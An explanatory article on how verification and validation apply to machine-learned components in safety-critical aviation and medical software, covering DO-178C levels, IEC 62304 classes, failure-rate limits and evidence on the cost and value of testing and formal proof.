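# How much verification and validation do machine-learned components need in safety-critical systems?

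## What are verification and validation, and what does machine learning change?

Verification and validation are the two kinds of checking that engineers do before a product goes into service. In verification, they check that the product meets its approved requirements. A requirement is a written statement, usually containing the word "shall", of something the product must do or a limit it must keep to. In validation, engineers check that the requirements and the finished product serve the real need. They judge the product by how well it does its job with typical users in realistic conditions. NASA's systems engineering handbook lists test, analysis, inspection and demonstration as methods for both verification and validation.

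A component can pass verification and still be unfit for use, as an invented example shows. A company builds a camera component for airliners that reads the signs beside taxiways and runways. The most important is the holding-position sign, which marks where an aircraft must stop until the controller clears it to continue. The requirement reads: "The component shall report every holding-position sign 10 to 16 metres ahead, in daylight and clear weather." The component finds every such sign in the tests, so it passes verification. In winter, snow covers half of each sign, and the pilots get no report. The component still meets its requirement because the requirement left out snow, an omission that only validation could have caught.

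A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people, so whether it is safety-critical depends on how it is used as much as on its software. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) built a research system that reads runway signs. They judged that a wrong reading has minor effects when the system only informs pilots who are already watching the taxiway, and more serious effects when it can trigger the brakes or guide an aircraft that taxis by itself. Standards require more evidence as the possible harm grows.

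### The V-shaped life cycle

Engineers usually draw the development of such software as a V. They write increasingly detailed descriptions of the product down the left arm, put the code at the bottom, and test up the right arm, checking each level against the description opposite it. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes how the left arm starts in aviation. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, allocate them to systems, assess how bad each failure would be, and pass the resulting requirements down to individual software and hardware items. DO-178C is the main standard for the software items.

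Suppose the sign reader's pictures blur when the aircraft moves fast, so the company decides that the component should stay silent above 30 knots. That decision travels through the V like this:

| Level | On the way down, engineers write | On the way up, engineers check |
|---|---|---|
| System | The system shall not show the crew unreliable sign readings | The whole system, on an aircraft or in a simulator |
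| Software requirements | The reader shall give no reading at ground speeds above 30 knots | The software running on its own computer |
| Design | Compare the speed input with 30; if it is greater, set the "valid" flag to false | Each module by itself, then the modules together |
| Code | if speed > 30 then valid := false | The text of the code, which a reviewer reads against the design |

Checking starts before the code exists, although the drawing suggests otherwise. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide to the previous edition of the standard, explains that verification accompanies every step because each step can introduce errors and testing at the end cannot add quality to a product. Validation also runs alongside development. A reviewer who questions whether 30 knots is the right limit is validating a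 requirement before anyone has written any code.

Traceability connects the two arms through recorded links from each requirement to the design, code and tests that address it, and back again. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) states the principle strictly, requiring every line of code to trace to a requirement and every requirement to code. Tracing in both directions exposes requirements that were never implemented and code that nobody asked for, which could do harm.

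In requirements-based testing, testers derive their tests from the written requirements, not from the code. A tester who starts from the code cannot notice a requirement that the programmer forgot, and tends to accept the program's output as correct. For the speed rule, a tester might try 20, 30, 31 and 50 knots. Four tests are enough because each stands for a whole class of inputs. For example, the program treats 20 knots exactly as it treats 12 or 27. Even so, Hayhurst and colleagues point out that requirements can be incomplete or too coarse, and that tests built on them cannot by themselves rule out extra functions hidden in the code. This is why the standards also call for measuring how much of the code the tests have exercised.

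### How engineers make a supervised model

The speed rule takes one line, but nobody knows how to write rules for what a sign looks like from every angle and in every light. The company therefore uses supervised learning for that part of the component, in which a program adjusts a model to fit examples labeled with the right answers.

Work begins with the data. Dmitriev and colleagues specified what the pictures for their sign reader had to contain: signs at three named US airports, in fair weather, rain, snow and fog, at four times of day, and within set ranges of distance, camera height and sideways offset. They made the pictures in flight simulators. If the pictures are photographs, people have to label them by marking where the object is and what it is. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes this step for a runway detector. Outside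 firms labelled the images in batches, following precise instructions, and the team checked a random sample of each batch.

The engineers then split the labelled pictures into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. They use the validation set to compare versions of the model and choose the settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers. They keep the test set aside until the end, to measure the finished model's performance on pictures they did not use to build it.

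Training itself is repetitive. The program runs some pictures through the model and computes a loss *L*, a number that grows with the distance between the model's answers and the labels. It then changes every weight *w* a little:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

The derivative ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss changes as *w* increases, so the program moves *w* in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate *η* scales each step. The runway-detector team used a base rate of 0.02 and four pictures per step. After many steps, the loss stops falling, and the weights have values that no engineer chose.

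Finally the engineers freeze the weights, convert the model into code for the aircraft's computer and install it. Some models instead keep adjusting themselves in service. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls these "learning" AI and will at first approve only "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed.

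In machine learning, a validation set is data used for tuning. A high score on it does not show that the component serves the pilots' need, which is what validation in the safety sense must show. The confusion is common enough that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addressed it in draft guidance in January 2025. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the agency's acknowledgement that AI developers use "validation" for data curation and model tuning. The FDA uses the word to mean confirming that a device consistently meets the requirements for its intended use, and RAPS reports that the agency wants companies to stop using it for training and tuning in their applications. The draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), from the international forum of medical regulators (IMDRF), also has one step for model building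 and tuning and a later one for verification and validation.

A score on the test set is better evidence, but only of how a network performs on data like the test set. One of the two networks in Dmitriev and colleagues' sign reader reached an average precision of 100% on its test set, which consisted of pictures from a flight simulator. No score on simulated pictures can show whether they resemble the real signs at Boston in fog, which is a validation question.

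### Which assumptions break

In 2019 two standards bodies, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, formed a joint committee to write rules for machine learning in aviation. *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021) reports that the committee had more than 500 members from manufacturers, authorities and research. In spring 2021 the committee published a gap analysis, which most people in the field call the statement of concerns. SAE International published it as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021), and EUROCAE as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (ER-022, 2021). The committee compared the existing standards for systems, software and hardware with the way people develop machine-learned components. According to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For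 Certifying AI*, it concluded that those standards are not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems.

Bezzecchi and colleagues are concerned that the standards do not provide for behaviour specified by data, and that gaps in the training data can produce unintended behaviour that the usual checks are less likely to find. They add that designers and users may be unable to explain what the model does, and that its statistical performance figures fit awkwardly with the conventional systems around it. These concerns are the judgement of experts who compared standards with a development process, and are not based on accidents or experiments. Still, the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, have both endorsed that judgement, and it is concrete enough to check against the sign reader.

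The V-model assumes that a team can write down the intended behaviour before it builds anything. Gabreau and colleagues observe that people very often apply machine learning to problems that are hard to specify, such as detecting pedestrians. "Every holding-position sign" is also an incomplete specification, because it doesn't say how much snow can cover a sign before it stops counting, and some of the conditions that matter are discovered only when the model fails a test. In practice, the images end up specifying the behaviour. Dmitriev and colleagues treat their datasets as high-level software requirements because the data directly define what the system does. But if the dataset is the only specification, there is nothing to check it against, so some written specification has to exist outside the data. Dmitriev and colleagues use a list of airports, weather and distances, and tag the image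 files so that each links back to the list, although the list can include only conditions that somebody thought of.

Traceable design is harder to preserve. The speed rule implements one requirement, and a reviewer can confirm in a minute that it does so correctly. A single trained weight, with a value of say −0.0137, helps compute the answer for signs of every type. Its value comes from thousands of small corrections, and no requirement explains why it is −0.0137 and not −0.0140. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, consider it practically impossible to map such values to specific functions, and conclude that a model cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives. Reviewers therefore lose a way to find errors. They can treat a line of hand-written code that traces to no requirement as a warning,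 but they cannot pick out a suspicious weight this way because no weight traces to a particular requirement.

Test results are also harder to generalise for a machine-learned component. A test at 20 knots stands for every speed up to 30 because the code handles them all in one branch, and testers can read where that branch begins. An image model has no such branches, and it has far too many possible inputs to test individually. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256<sup>10,000</sup> possible versions, or roughly 10<sup>24,082</sup>. Testers can group images under labels such as "fog, 12 metres", but the model may still read one foggy sign correctly and miss the next. *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (2021) notes that partitioning a neural network's inputs does not guarantee that the network will treat all the inputs in a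 group alike. The paper therefore claims only that the members of a group are equivalent as far as the available tests show.

### What carries over

A frozen model is ordinary executable software. Each unit in a typical network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function, for instance

*y* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

where *b* is one more trained number. A programmer can write code from that description and a reviewer can check the code against it. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel therefore propose to hand the trained model to the software team as a set of detailed, low-level requirements. Reading will show whether the code does the sums correctly. It will not show whether the weights are good ones. The joint committee also treats the deployed model as software: SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides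 on the committee's draft standard, describes it as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

A frozen model also usually gives the same output for the same input. The sign reader does, because the same picture puts the same numbers through the same sums each time. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the outputs of these models as "neither random nor unpredictable". *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that DO-178C's traceability assumes such repeatability and that a trained network does not satisfy the assumption. The second claim is wrong for the sign reader, but the paper is right that the written requirements do not determine the network's behaviour, which depends on the weights.

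A fixed model does not always give the same output for the same input. Some processors add numbers in parallel and in varying order, so rounding can change the last digits of the result. Software frameworks offer a deterministic mode to prevent this, and the runway-detector team used one. Many language models choose each word by a weighted random draw, so their outputs can also vary, as *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* notes. If a model is repeatable, a failed test will fail again, which helps engineers find the fault, but repeatability does not show how the model will handle a picture that differs by a few pixels.

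After installing a trained model on the aircraft, engineers have to show that it still performs as it did on the training computers. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that differences between the two environments can introduce subtle discrepancies.

Machine learning leaves much of the surrounding work unchanged. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel find that DO-178C's objectives for planning, configuration management (control over versions and changes), quality assurance and dealings with the certification authority hardly depend on the technology, and that a machine-learned component can meet them at any level of criticality. They also find that a low-criticality component can meet every applicable objective if it is trained before the software life cycle begins, because the standard does not require low-level requirements at that level and developers therefore do not have to trace the weights.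 At higher levels, where tracing is required, the committee's draft relies on learning assurance, a set of planned checks on the data and the training process.

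## How much verification do aviation and medical software standards require?

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, and IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, set objectives rather than a number of hours or a share of the budget for verification. Assessors assign the software a level based on how much harm its failure could do, and that level determines which objectives the developers must meet.

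The objective counts below measure how many kinds of evidence each DO-178C level requires, and they are a poor guide to the work involved. For example, showing that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements is one objective, but it might take a week for a team with 40 requirements and most of a year for a team with 4,000.

### How a hazard assessment sets the level

Under DO-178C, a separate safety assessment of the aircraft and its systems determines the software's level. Safety engineers work out how each system function could fail, whether by stopping, working incorrectly, or acting when it shouldn't. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, observes that losing a function is often less serious than a wrong or unwanted action. The engineers rate the worst effect on the aircraft, and that rating sets the software's level.

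For example, if the sign reader only informs the pilots, its software gets level D. But if its readings command the brakes, a false reading could stop an airliner on a runway that another aircraft is about to use. The engineers would rate that failure far more severely, and the same code, with the same trained weights, might need level A or B.

Regulators also attach a failure-rate limit to each of the three most serious ratings. Rushby gives these figures:

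| Failure condition | Typical effect | How rare it must be | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew | Remote | 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or a crew too overloaded to work reliably | Extremely remote | 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | 10<sup>−9</sup> |

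Each limit applies to a failure condition of a system, such as the loss of all wheel braking, whatever combination of faults causes it. According to Sofema (2024), an aviation training firm, the European rules require catastrophic failures to be improbable and also require designers to assume that any single part can fail, however unlikely that is, and ensure that no such failure is catastrophic. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule, standardised the American criteria for airliner systems, including flight controls and engines. The accompanying FAA advisory circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes acceptable ways to comply and lets applicants propose others.

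Rushby shows where the figure of 10<sup>−9</sup> could come from. Assume 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, and on each aircraft 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions apiece:

100 × 3,000 × 33 ≈ 10<sup>7</sup> flight hours

10 × 10 = 100 failure conditions

1 / (10<sup>7</sup> × 100) = 10<sup>−9</sup> per condition per flight hour

At that rate, the fleet would have, on average, about one catastrophic failure in its lifetime. Accident records also lead to the 10<sup>−9</sup> figure. An earlier generation of aircraft had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those were caused by system failures. That is 10<sup>−7</sup> per flight hour, and dividing it among 100 failure conditions gives 10<sup>−9</sup> for each.

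The assumptions are out of date, as Rushby acknowledges. Manufacturers now build some aircraft types in the thousands. If 5,000 aircraft flew the same hours with every condition exactly at its limit, the fleet would have about 50 catastrophic failures on average. Regulators keep the figure as an approximate aid to engineering judgement.

### What DO-178C requires at each level

Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), which recognises DO-178C in Europe, applicants should satisfy every objective for the level assigned to their software. DO-178C groups its objectives in ten tables, five of which (A-3 to A-7) cover verification.

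| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Verification objectives | Share | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 43 | 61% | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 41 | 59% | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 34 | 55% | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 9 | 35% | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The totals are consistent with *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), which reconstructed the reasoning behind DO-178C objective by objective for the FAA. It lists 26 objectives for level D: 2 for planning, 4 for development, 9 for verification, 6 for configuration management, 2 for quality assurance and 3 for liaison with the certification authority. Older texts often give 66, 65, 57 and 28 for levels A to D, which are the counts from the previous edition, DO-178B. Rushby also uses the DO-178B counts.

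Sources disagree about how many objectives require independence. *DO-178C Guidance*, from the testing-tool maker Rapita Systems, gives 33, 21, 8 and 5 for levels A to D, three more than the table above at every level. Holloway and Graydon list 13 verification objectives that require independence at level B, and the five for quality assurance bring the total to 18, which matches the table. *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, from the toolmaker LDRA, shows independence requirements only in the tables for verification and quality assurance. Rapita Systems' extra three are probably the liaison objectives, which are the same at every level.

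Independence requires only that someone other than the developer of an item check it. That person can work for the same company and the same manager. LDRA adds that a qualified tool can replace the second person. Where independence is required, the programmer who wrote the code may not write the tests for its low-level requirements, but may write the tests for its high-level ones.

Of the 43 verification objectives at level A, 7 concern the high-level requirements, 13 the design, 9 the source code and its integration, 5 the tests of the executable program, and 9 the quality and completeness of the testing. Engineers meet most of the 29 objectives in the first three groups by review and analysis, which are difficult to do with trained weights.

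At level D, developers have to show that the high-level requirements are accurate, consistent, and traceable to the system's requirements, and that the finished program meets them on the computer it will run on. Their tests must cover every high-level requirement, but they don't have to measure how much of the code the tests ran. Holloway and Graydon find that robustness testing, which uses abnormal inputs, already applies at level D against the high-level requirements, although Rapita Systems lists it as an addition at level C.

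Level C adds 36 objectives, the largest increase of any level, and 25 of them are for verification. Developers must write low-level requirements, detailed enough to code from, and test the program against those as well. They must also reach statement coverage, which means the tests run every statement at least once. One test at 50 knots is enough to cover the sign reader's speed rule, "if speed > 30 then valid := false".

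Level B adds seven objectives. Three concern whether the requirements and design suit the computer that will run the software, and three concern whether the design and code are verifiable. The seventh is decision coverage, which requires each decision in the program to come out true at least once and false at least once during testing. At this level, the speed rule needs a second test, say at 20 knots, in which the flag doesn't change.

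Level A adds only two objectives. One is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. This makes no difference to the speed rule, which has one condition, but it would if the rule read "if speed > 30 or the camera is faulty". The other objective covers compiler-generated machine code that does not trace directly to the source. Level A also requires independent checking for 25 verification objectives, compared with 13 at level B and none at level C.

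Levels C, B and A have the same 28 non-verification objectives, so every objective that levels B and A add is a verification objective. When a failure would be more dangerous, the standard requires more checking of the same development process.

Holloway and Graydon looked in DO-178C and its official supporting document for the reasons these objectives are assigned to these levels, and in most cases found none. They report that the committee broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed much less on why, and least on which objectives each level should require. Rushby defends such standards as accumulated experience, which is a respectable basis for choosing objectives. But it means that nobody calculated the increase from 62 objectives at level C to 69 at level B, and nobody can work out from those counts how much safer level B software is.

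### Why software gets no failure rate

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes DO-178C's warning that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". A reader of Rapita Systems' guide could easily miss this and conclude that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, because the guide prints the failure rates in a column beside the software levels.

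Hardware parts corrode and crack, so they have failure rates that engineers can measure. Software does not wear out. It fails whenever a situation arises that its developers handled wrongly. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it were started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failing, then fail on 29 February 2020.

Daniels and Tudor also cite the opposing view of Ladkin and Littlewood, who accept that software fails systematically but point out that nobody knows when an input that triggers a failure will arrive. On that view, failures are random for practical purposes, and the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accepts statistical methods for software. Their argument seems right in principle, since uncertainty about the inputs is enough to make a probability meaningful, but the leap-year program shows how badly an estimate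 can go wrong when past inputs differ from future ones. DO-178C relies on a narrower argument than either side. Its drafters knew of published methods for predicting reliability from development data but left them out because they could place no confidence in the results.

Systems must meet limits on how often they fail, while their software must meet objectives about correctness. It is unclear how more evidence of correctness amounts to a lower failure rate, which Rushby calls a conundrum. For development errors, EASA stipulates that "extremely improbable" means a required level of confidence in the development process, such as level A. Airbus had objected in comments on a 2016 proposal that a level is not a safety objective.

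Rushby prefers an idea that he credits to Littlewood and others. Call software perfect if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Assessors cannot be sure that a program is perfect, but they can judge how likely it is, and more verification should make it likelier. Since perfect software does not fail,

P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

If assessors put the chance that the software is imperfect at 1 in 100, and think an imperfect version would fail in 1 of every 1,000 uses, the probability of failure in any one use is 1 in 100,000. Multiplying the two numbers in this way shows how extra checking could lower a failure rate, but both are matters of judgement here, and DO-178C does not provide values for either.

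Perfection in this sense also depends on having the right requirements, which DO-178C takes as given. Holloway and Graydon warn that a software team that follows the standard may correctly implement bad requirements it was given.

### What IEC 62304 requires

The International Electrotechnical Commission published IEC 62304 in 2006 and amended it in 2015. It covers software inside a medical device and software that is itself a medical device. It has three safety classes: A if no injury is possible, B if a non-serious injury is possible, and C if death or serious injury is possible. An injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage.

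The manufacturer sets the software's class. Kaestner, a member of the group that drafted the latest version of IEC 62304, describes the procedure in *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304*. The manufacturer first looks for hazardous situations that a software failure could contribute to. If there are none, the software is class A. Otherwise, the manufacturer judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, given any protection outside the software. The software is still class A if the risk is acceptable, and otherwise it is class B or C, depending on how serious the injury could be.

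Throughout the classification, the manufacturer must assume a 100% probability that the software will fail. For example, the software in a pump that delivers a painkiller could fail and run the motor at full speed. An overdose can stop a patient's breathing, so the software is class C. A mechanical valve that limits the flow to a harmless rate could bring it down to class A. A limit programmed into the same software would not lower the class, because the failure might disable it. The pump's benefit to patients does not justify a lower class either.

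MathWorks' *IEC 62304*, from the company behind the MATLAB engineering software, sets out which development activities each class requires:

| Activity | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development planning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Requirements analysis | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Architectural design | – | Yes | Yes |
| Detailed design | – | – | Yes |
| Unit implementation and verification | – | Yes | Yes |
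| Integration and integration testing | – | Yes | Yes |
| System testing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Release | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The detailed clauses within these activities also differ by class. For example, a class A team writes code but does not have to verify each unit, the smallest piece of software defined in the standard. All three classes also need processes for maintenance, risk management, configuration management and fixing reported problems.

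Unlike DO-178C, the standard sets no percentage of statements or decisions that tests must cover, even in class C. A manufacturer must verify the units and keep records, but it chooses the method. Kaestner notes that the format of those records is also open, and that a good ticketing system may be enough to link unit designs to unit tests. A company with class C pump software could adopt MC/DC or rely on code reviews and a modest set of tests, but it would have to defend its choice to an auditor.

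IEC's *Medical device software* (2006), the text of IEC 62304, also excludes validation and final release of the device, even when the device consists entirely of software. A diagnostic model can therefore pass every activity in the table and still be of no use to doctors. For validation, manufacturers turn to ISO 13485, a quality management standard that requires them to validate the design of the finished product, and to IEC 82304-1, which covers health software sold as a product. Kaestner also treats ISO 14971, the risk management standard, as a prerequisite because IEC 62304 does not work as intended without it.

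### Where the second edition stands

Work on a second edition has been slow. Kaestner explained in a webinar for Jama Software that an earlier attempt stalled because the main parties could not agree. The working group circulated a new committee draft in 2025 and received almost 1,500 comments. In July 2026 the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, reported that the group was about to issue a second committee draft. It did not expect a final draft before 2028 and thought publication might be delayed until 2029. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* had announced publication for 12 August 2026, but the group could not have met that date because it was still revising a committee draft in July. The 2006 text with its 2015 amendment remains the version to use.

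According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), two levels of rigour would replace the three classes, with level I replacing class A and level II replacing classes B and C. The Johner Institute reports that the German committee has discussed letting manufacturers restore the distinction between B and C in their development plans. The new edition would also cover health software that is not a medical device. As drafted, it would change little for learned components. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports that the July 2026 working draft gives guidance on AI only in an annex, which adds no mandatory requirements.

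### Who checks, and what a lower level leaves out

DO-178C is the more prescriptive standard about evidence because it fixes the coverage criterion for each level and restricts who may do certain checks. It is less rigid about method. Holloway and Graydon point out that its activities are suggestions, which applicants may replace if the authority approves. EASA will also consider an entirely different means of compliance if it gives equivalent safety. According to Rushby, replacing an old method with a new one is difficult in practice because the new method has to serve the intent of the objective, which the standard rarely states. He also suggests that one detailed list suits aviation better than medicine because airliners resemble one another, whereas medical devices range from simple monitors to radiotherapy machines.

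Aviation authorities evaluate software as part of an aircraft, an engine or an approved piece of equipment. In Europe, the applicant submits specified records to EASA and must produce others on request. The FAA relies heavily on designated engineering representatives, who work for the applicant companies but are approved by the FAA. The representatives review each project at set stages, well before the software is finished. Rushby grants that this arrangement can look like a conflict of interest, but argues that these engineers know their systems better than outsiders could and that using them allows far more people to take part in the oversight.

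Outside scrutiny of medical software is less uniform. IEC leaves it to independent certification bodies to attest that products conform to its standards. MathWorks describes IEC 62304 as widely accepted by American and European regulators. However, according to the Johner Institute, the amended version is not yet a harmonised standard in the European Union, a status that would let manufacturers use the standard to show that they meet the law.

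The checks are similar at the bottom of both scales. Level D aviation software and class A medical software both need written requirements and tests of the finished program, but neither requires developers to measure code coverage or test the parts separately. EASA does not count the source code of level D software as part of the approved design. Level D is the natural place to introduce a learned component because there are no low-level requirements to trace.

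A low software level is safe only if the hazard assessment behind it is right. Holloway and Graydon note that software placed at level D by mistake is more likely to contain undetected critical errors, and that placing software too high wastes effort. External protection can justify a lower rating, as the pump's valve does, but more verification does not always make up for missing protection. Daniels and Tudor report that EASA will not accept development and quality assurance as the only defence against a common error that could disable all the flight controls. A change of use can also make the assigned level too low. If the company later connects its level D sign reader to the brakes and the new assessment calls for level A, the software will have met 9 of the 43 verification objectives required at level A.

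## How much of a project's effort goes into verification, and does it buy safety?

In the best-measured case, a British naval project, testing and proof took 44% of the effort. Estimates for avionics vary widely and come with little or no supporting data.

### The share of effort

King, Hammond and colleagues, in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, recorded effort and faults on SHOLIS, a system that warns a ship's crew when conditions are unsafe for helicopters to take off or land. The project started in 1993 and took 19 person-years. The British defence standard that applied to it demanded formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software. The engineers therefore wrote much of the specification in a mathematical notation called Z, and proved properties of both the specification and the most critical code. *Fault Breakdown* gives the figures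 for each phase:

| Phase | Share of effort | Share of faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 5% | 3.25% |
| Proofs about the Z specification and design | 2.5% | 16% |
| High-level design | 2% | 1.5% |
| Detailed design, coding and informal tests | 17% | 26.25% |
| Unit tests | 25% | 15.75% |
| Integration tests | 1% | 1.25% |
| Proofs about the code | 4.5% | 5.25% |
| System validation tests | 9.5% | 21.5% |
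| Acceptance tests | 1.5% | 1.25% |
| Management, training and other work | 32% | 8% |

The six phases of testing and proof add up to 44% of the effort, compared with 24% for specification, design and coding. The last row includes another 4% for an independent team's checks other than testing, so 48% would be equally fair.

Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, write that verification on an avionics project can cost up to seven times as much as the rest of development. That would make verification 87.5% of the total, whereas the SHOLIS ratio is less than two to one. Their source is a NASA call for research proposals. The figure may be true of some project, but it can't be checked because they name no project or data behind it.

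Other figures come from vendors. In *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, a white paper from the consulting firm AFuzion, Hilderman estimates that DO-178C adds 25% to 40% to the initial cost of software. He puts level D at 15% above ordinary commercial software of medium quality, and level C at 35% more effort than level D. Level C software would then cost about 55% more than ordinary software (1.15 × 1.35 ≈ 1.55), which is above his overall range. He bases his estimates on the firm's work on more than 250 projects but doesn't publish the data. He also says that products developed under the standard have 80% to 90% fewer returns, but gives no source.

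His ranking of the levels is more believable than his percentages. He finds the largest increase between levels D and C, where the standard also adds the most objectives, and only a minor one between B and A.

None of these figures covers medical software. IEC 62304 lets manufacturers choose their own verification methods, so verification effort probably varies more among medical companies than among avionics companies working at the same assurance level.

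### What developers told the FAA

In the late 1990s, aviation companies complained that FAA approval of software took too much time and money and that some required activities added little. The FAA commissioned five independent specialists to investigate. Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues (*Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification*, 1999) gathered more than 200 concerns at a public workshop, condensed them into 14 issues and had a second workshop rank them. They then wrote a questionnaire of over 200 questions about the most important issues.

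No public list of aviation software developers existed, so the team could not draw a random sample. It approached American companies with experience of DO-178B, the edition then in force, and more than 70 of them registered 416 people. The University of Virginia's survey centre ran the survey from mid-December 1998 to mid-February 1999. It removed names and employers from the replies because people were commenting on their own regulator. Three hundred people (72%) replied, and 292 of the replies were usable. Over 65% of respondents had at least ten years' experience in aviation software, and about 84% had worked on level A or B software. However, almost 20% had not yet completed a DO-178B project, and the companies chose who took part.

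Section F of the questionnaire was about MC/DC, a demanding form of code coverage that only level A requires. Only the roughly 60% of respondents with level A experience saw these questions. Some rows below add up to less than 100% in the published results.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How difficult is MC/DC to achieve? | Trivially simple 2%, moderately simple 19%, moderately difficult 55.5%, extremely difficult 23% |
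| How much does it cost? | Negligible 1%, small 16%, substantial 67.5%, nearly prohibitive 7% |
| How often has it found errors? | Never 12%, rarely 59%, occasionally 25%, frequently 4% |
| How valuable is it for level A systems? | No value 10%, marginal 40%, somewhat valuable 40%, extremely valuable 7.5% |
| How much would your company spend on it if DO-178B did not require it? | Nothing 10%, substantially less 61%, almost as much 19%, the same 5% |

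Errors found this way were rare, but some were serious. Of the 116 people who had found any, 21 said they had found safety-critical ones, 77 said they had not, and 18 did not know or declined to answer. Several of the 21 may have been describing the same error. One respondent said the errors were rare but the hardest to find. Another said that knowing the requirement was coming had improved the design, a benefit that doesn't show up in a count of errors.

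Respondents were much happier with other expensive parts of the standard than with MC/DC. For traceability, 55% called the cost substantial, but 87% thought the requirement valuable and almost 66% said they would do as much or nearly as much if the standard didn't require it. For independent checking, the corresponding figures were 47%, 82% and 58.5%. Only 24% would have done the same amount of MC/DC work, so the cost of verification alone doesn't explain their complaints.

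Some of the cost may have come from misunderstanding MC/DC. It is supposed to show how thorough the requirements-based tests are, but 32.5% of the level A group said they did structural coverage independently of those tests. Thirteen people said they had performed MC/DC on neither the source code nor the compiled code, when the number should have been zero.

Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, report a case study more favorable to MC/DC, in which Dupuy and Leveson added tests to reach MC/DC and found important errors that functional testing had missed. The extra tests did not cost significantly more than reaching a weaker level of coverage. This need not contradict the survey, which covered the total cost of MC/DC rather than its added cost over the decision coverage that level B already requires.

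The survey is good evidence of what experienced developers believed in 1999, when tools were scarcer, but it cannot settle whether MC/DC works. Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that opinions about MC/DC's efficacy might not match its actual efficacy.

### Replacing some tests with proof

On SHOLIS, the proofs about the specification and design found 16% of the faults with 2.5% of the effort, while unit tests found about the same share with 25%. Proof therefore found roughly ten times as many faults per hour of work as unit testing. The comparison includes the time spent preparing the proofs but not writing the Z specification, which the company would have written anyway.

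King and colleagues caution that this result comes from a commercial project, not an experiment, and that they did not compare how serious the faults were. The people doing the proofs were experienced mathematicians. Some faults came to light only because someone had to understand the specification precisely enough to prove something about it, and noticed that it described the wrong behaviour.

Proof and testing also caught different things. Unit tests exposed faults in two critical calculations that proof did not catch, because the proof tools could not reason precisely about rounding. Proofs about the code mostly revealed errors, such as numerical overflow, that would occur only in very unlikely circumstances. But they also revealed a sequence of events that broke a condition the safety argument relied on. A developer then put the system into a clearly invalid state by pressing a few buttons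 at the test installation.

Airbus went further and, according to Moy and Ledinot, replaced some unit tests with "unit proof" for parts of the critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M. The company adopted formal verification tools in 2001 (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*). In unit proof, an engineer writes each low-level requirement as a logical statement of what a function may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs. Once the C code has been produced, a tool tries to prove that it meets the statement for every permitted input. Because the proof concerns source code, Airbus also has to check that the compiler preserves the proved properties. The company reports less effort overall, especially in maintenance, but gives no figure.

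Dassault Aviation's control engineers used to spend about a person-month on every release of flight-control software for its Falcon jets, checking by hand that abnormal inputs could not violate a few hundred internal conditions. Setting up an automated proof also takes about a person-month, so it saves no effort on the first release. Later releases can reuse the set-up, which saves roughly a person-month each time. The proof replaced manual analysis rather than testing, since Dassault had never tested for these violations.

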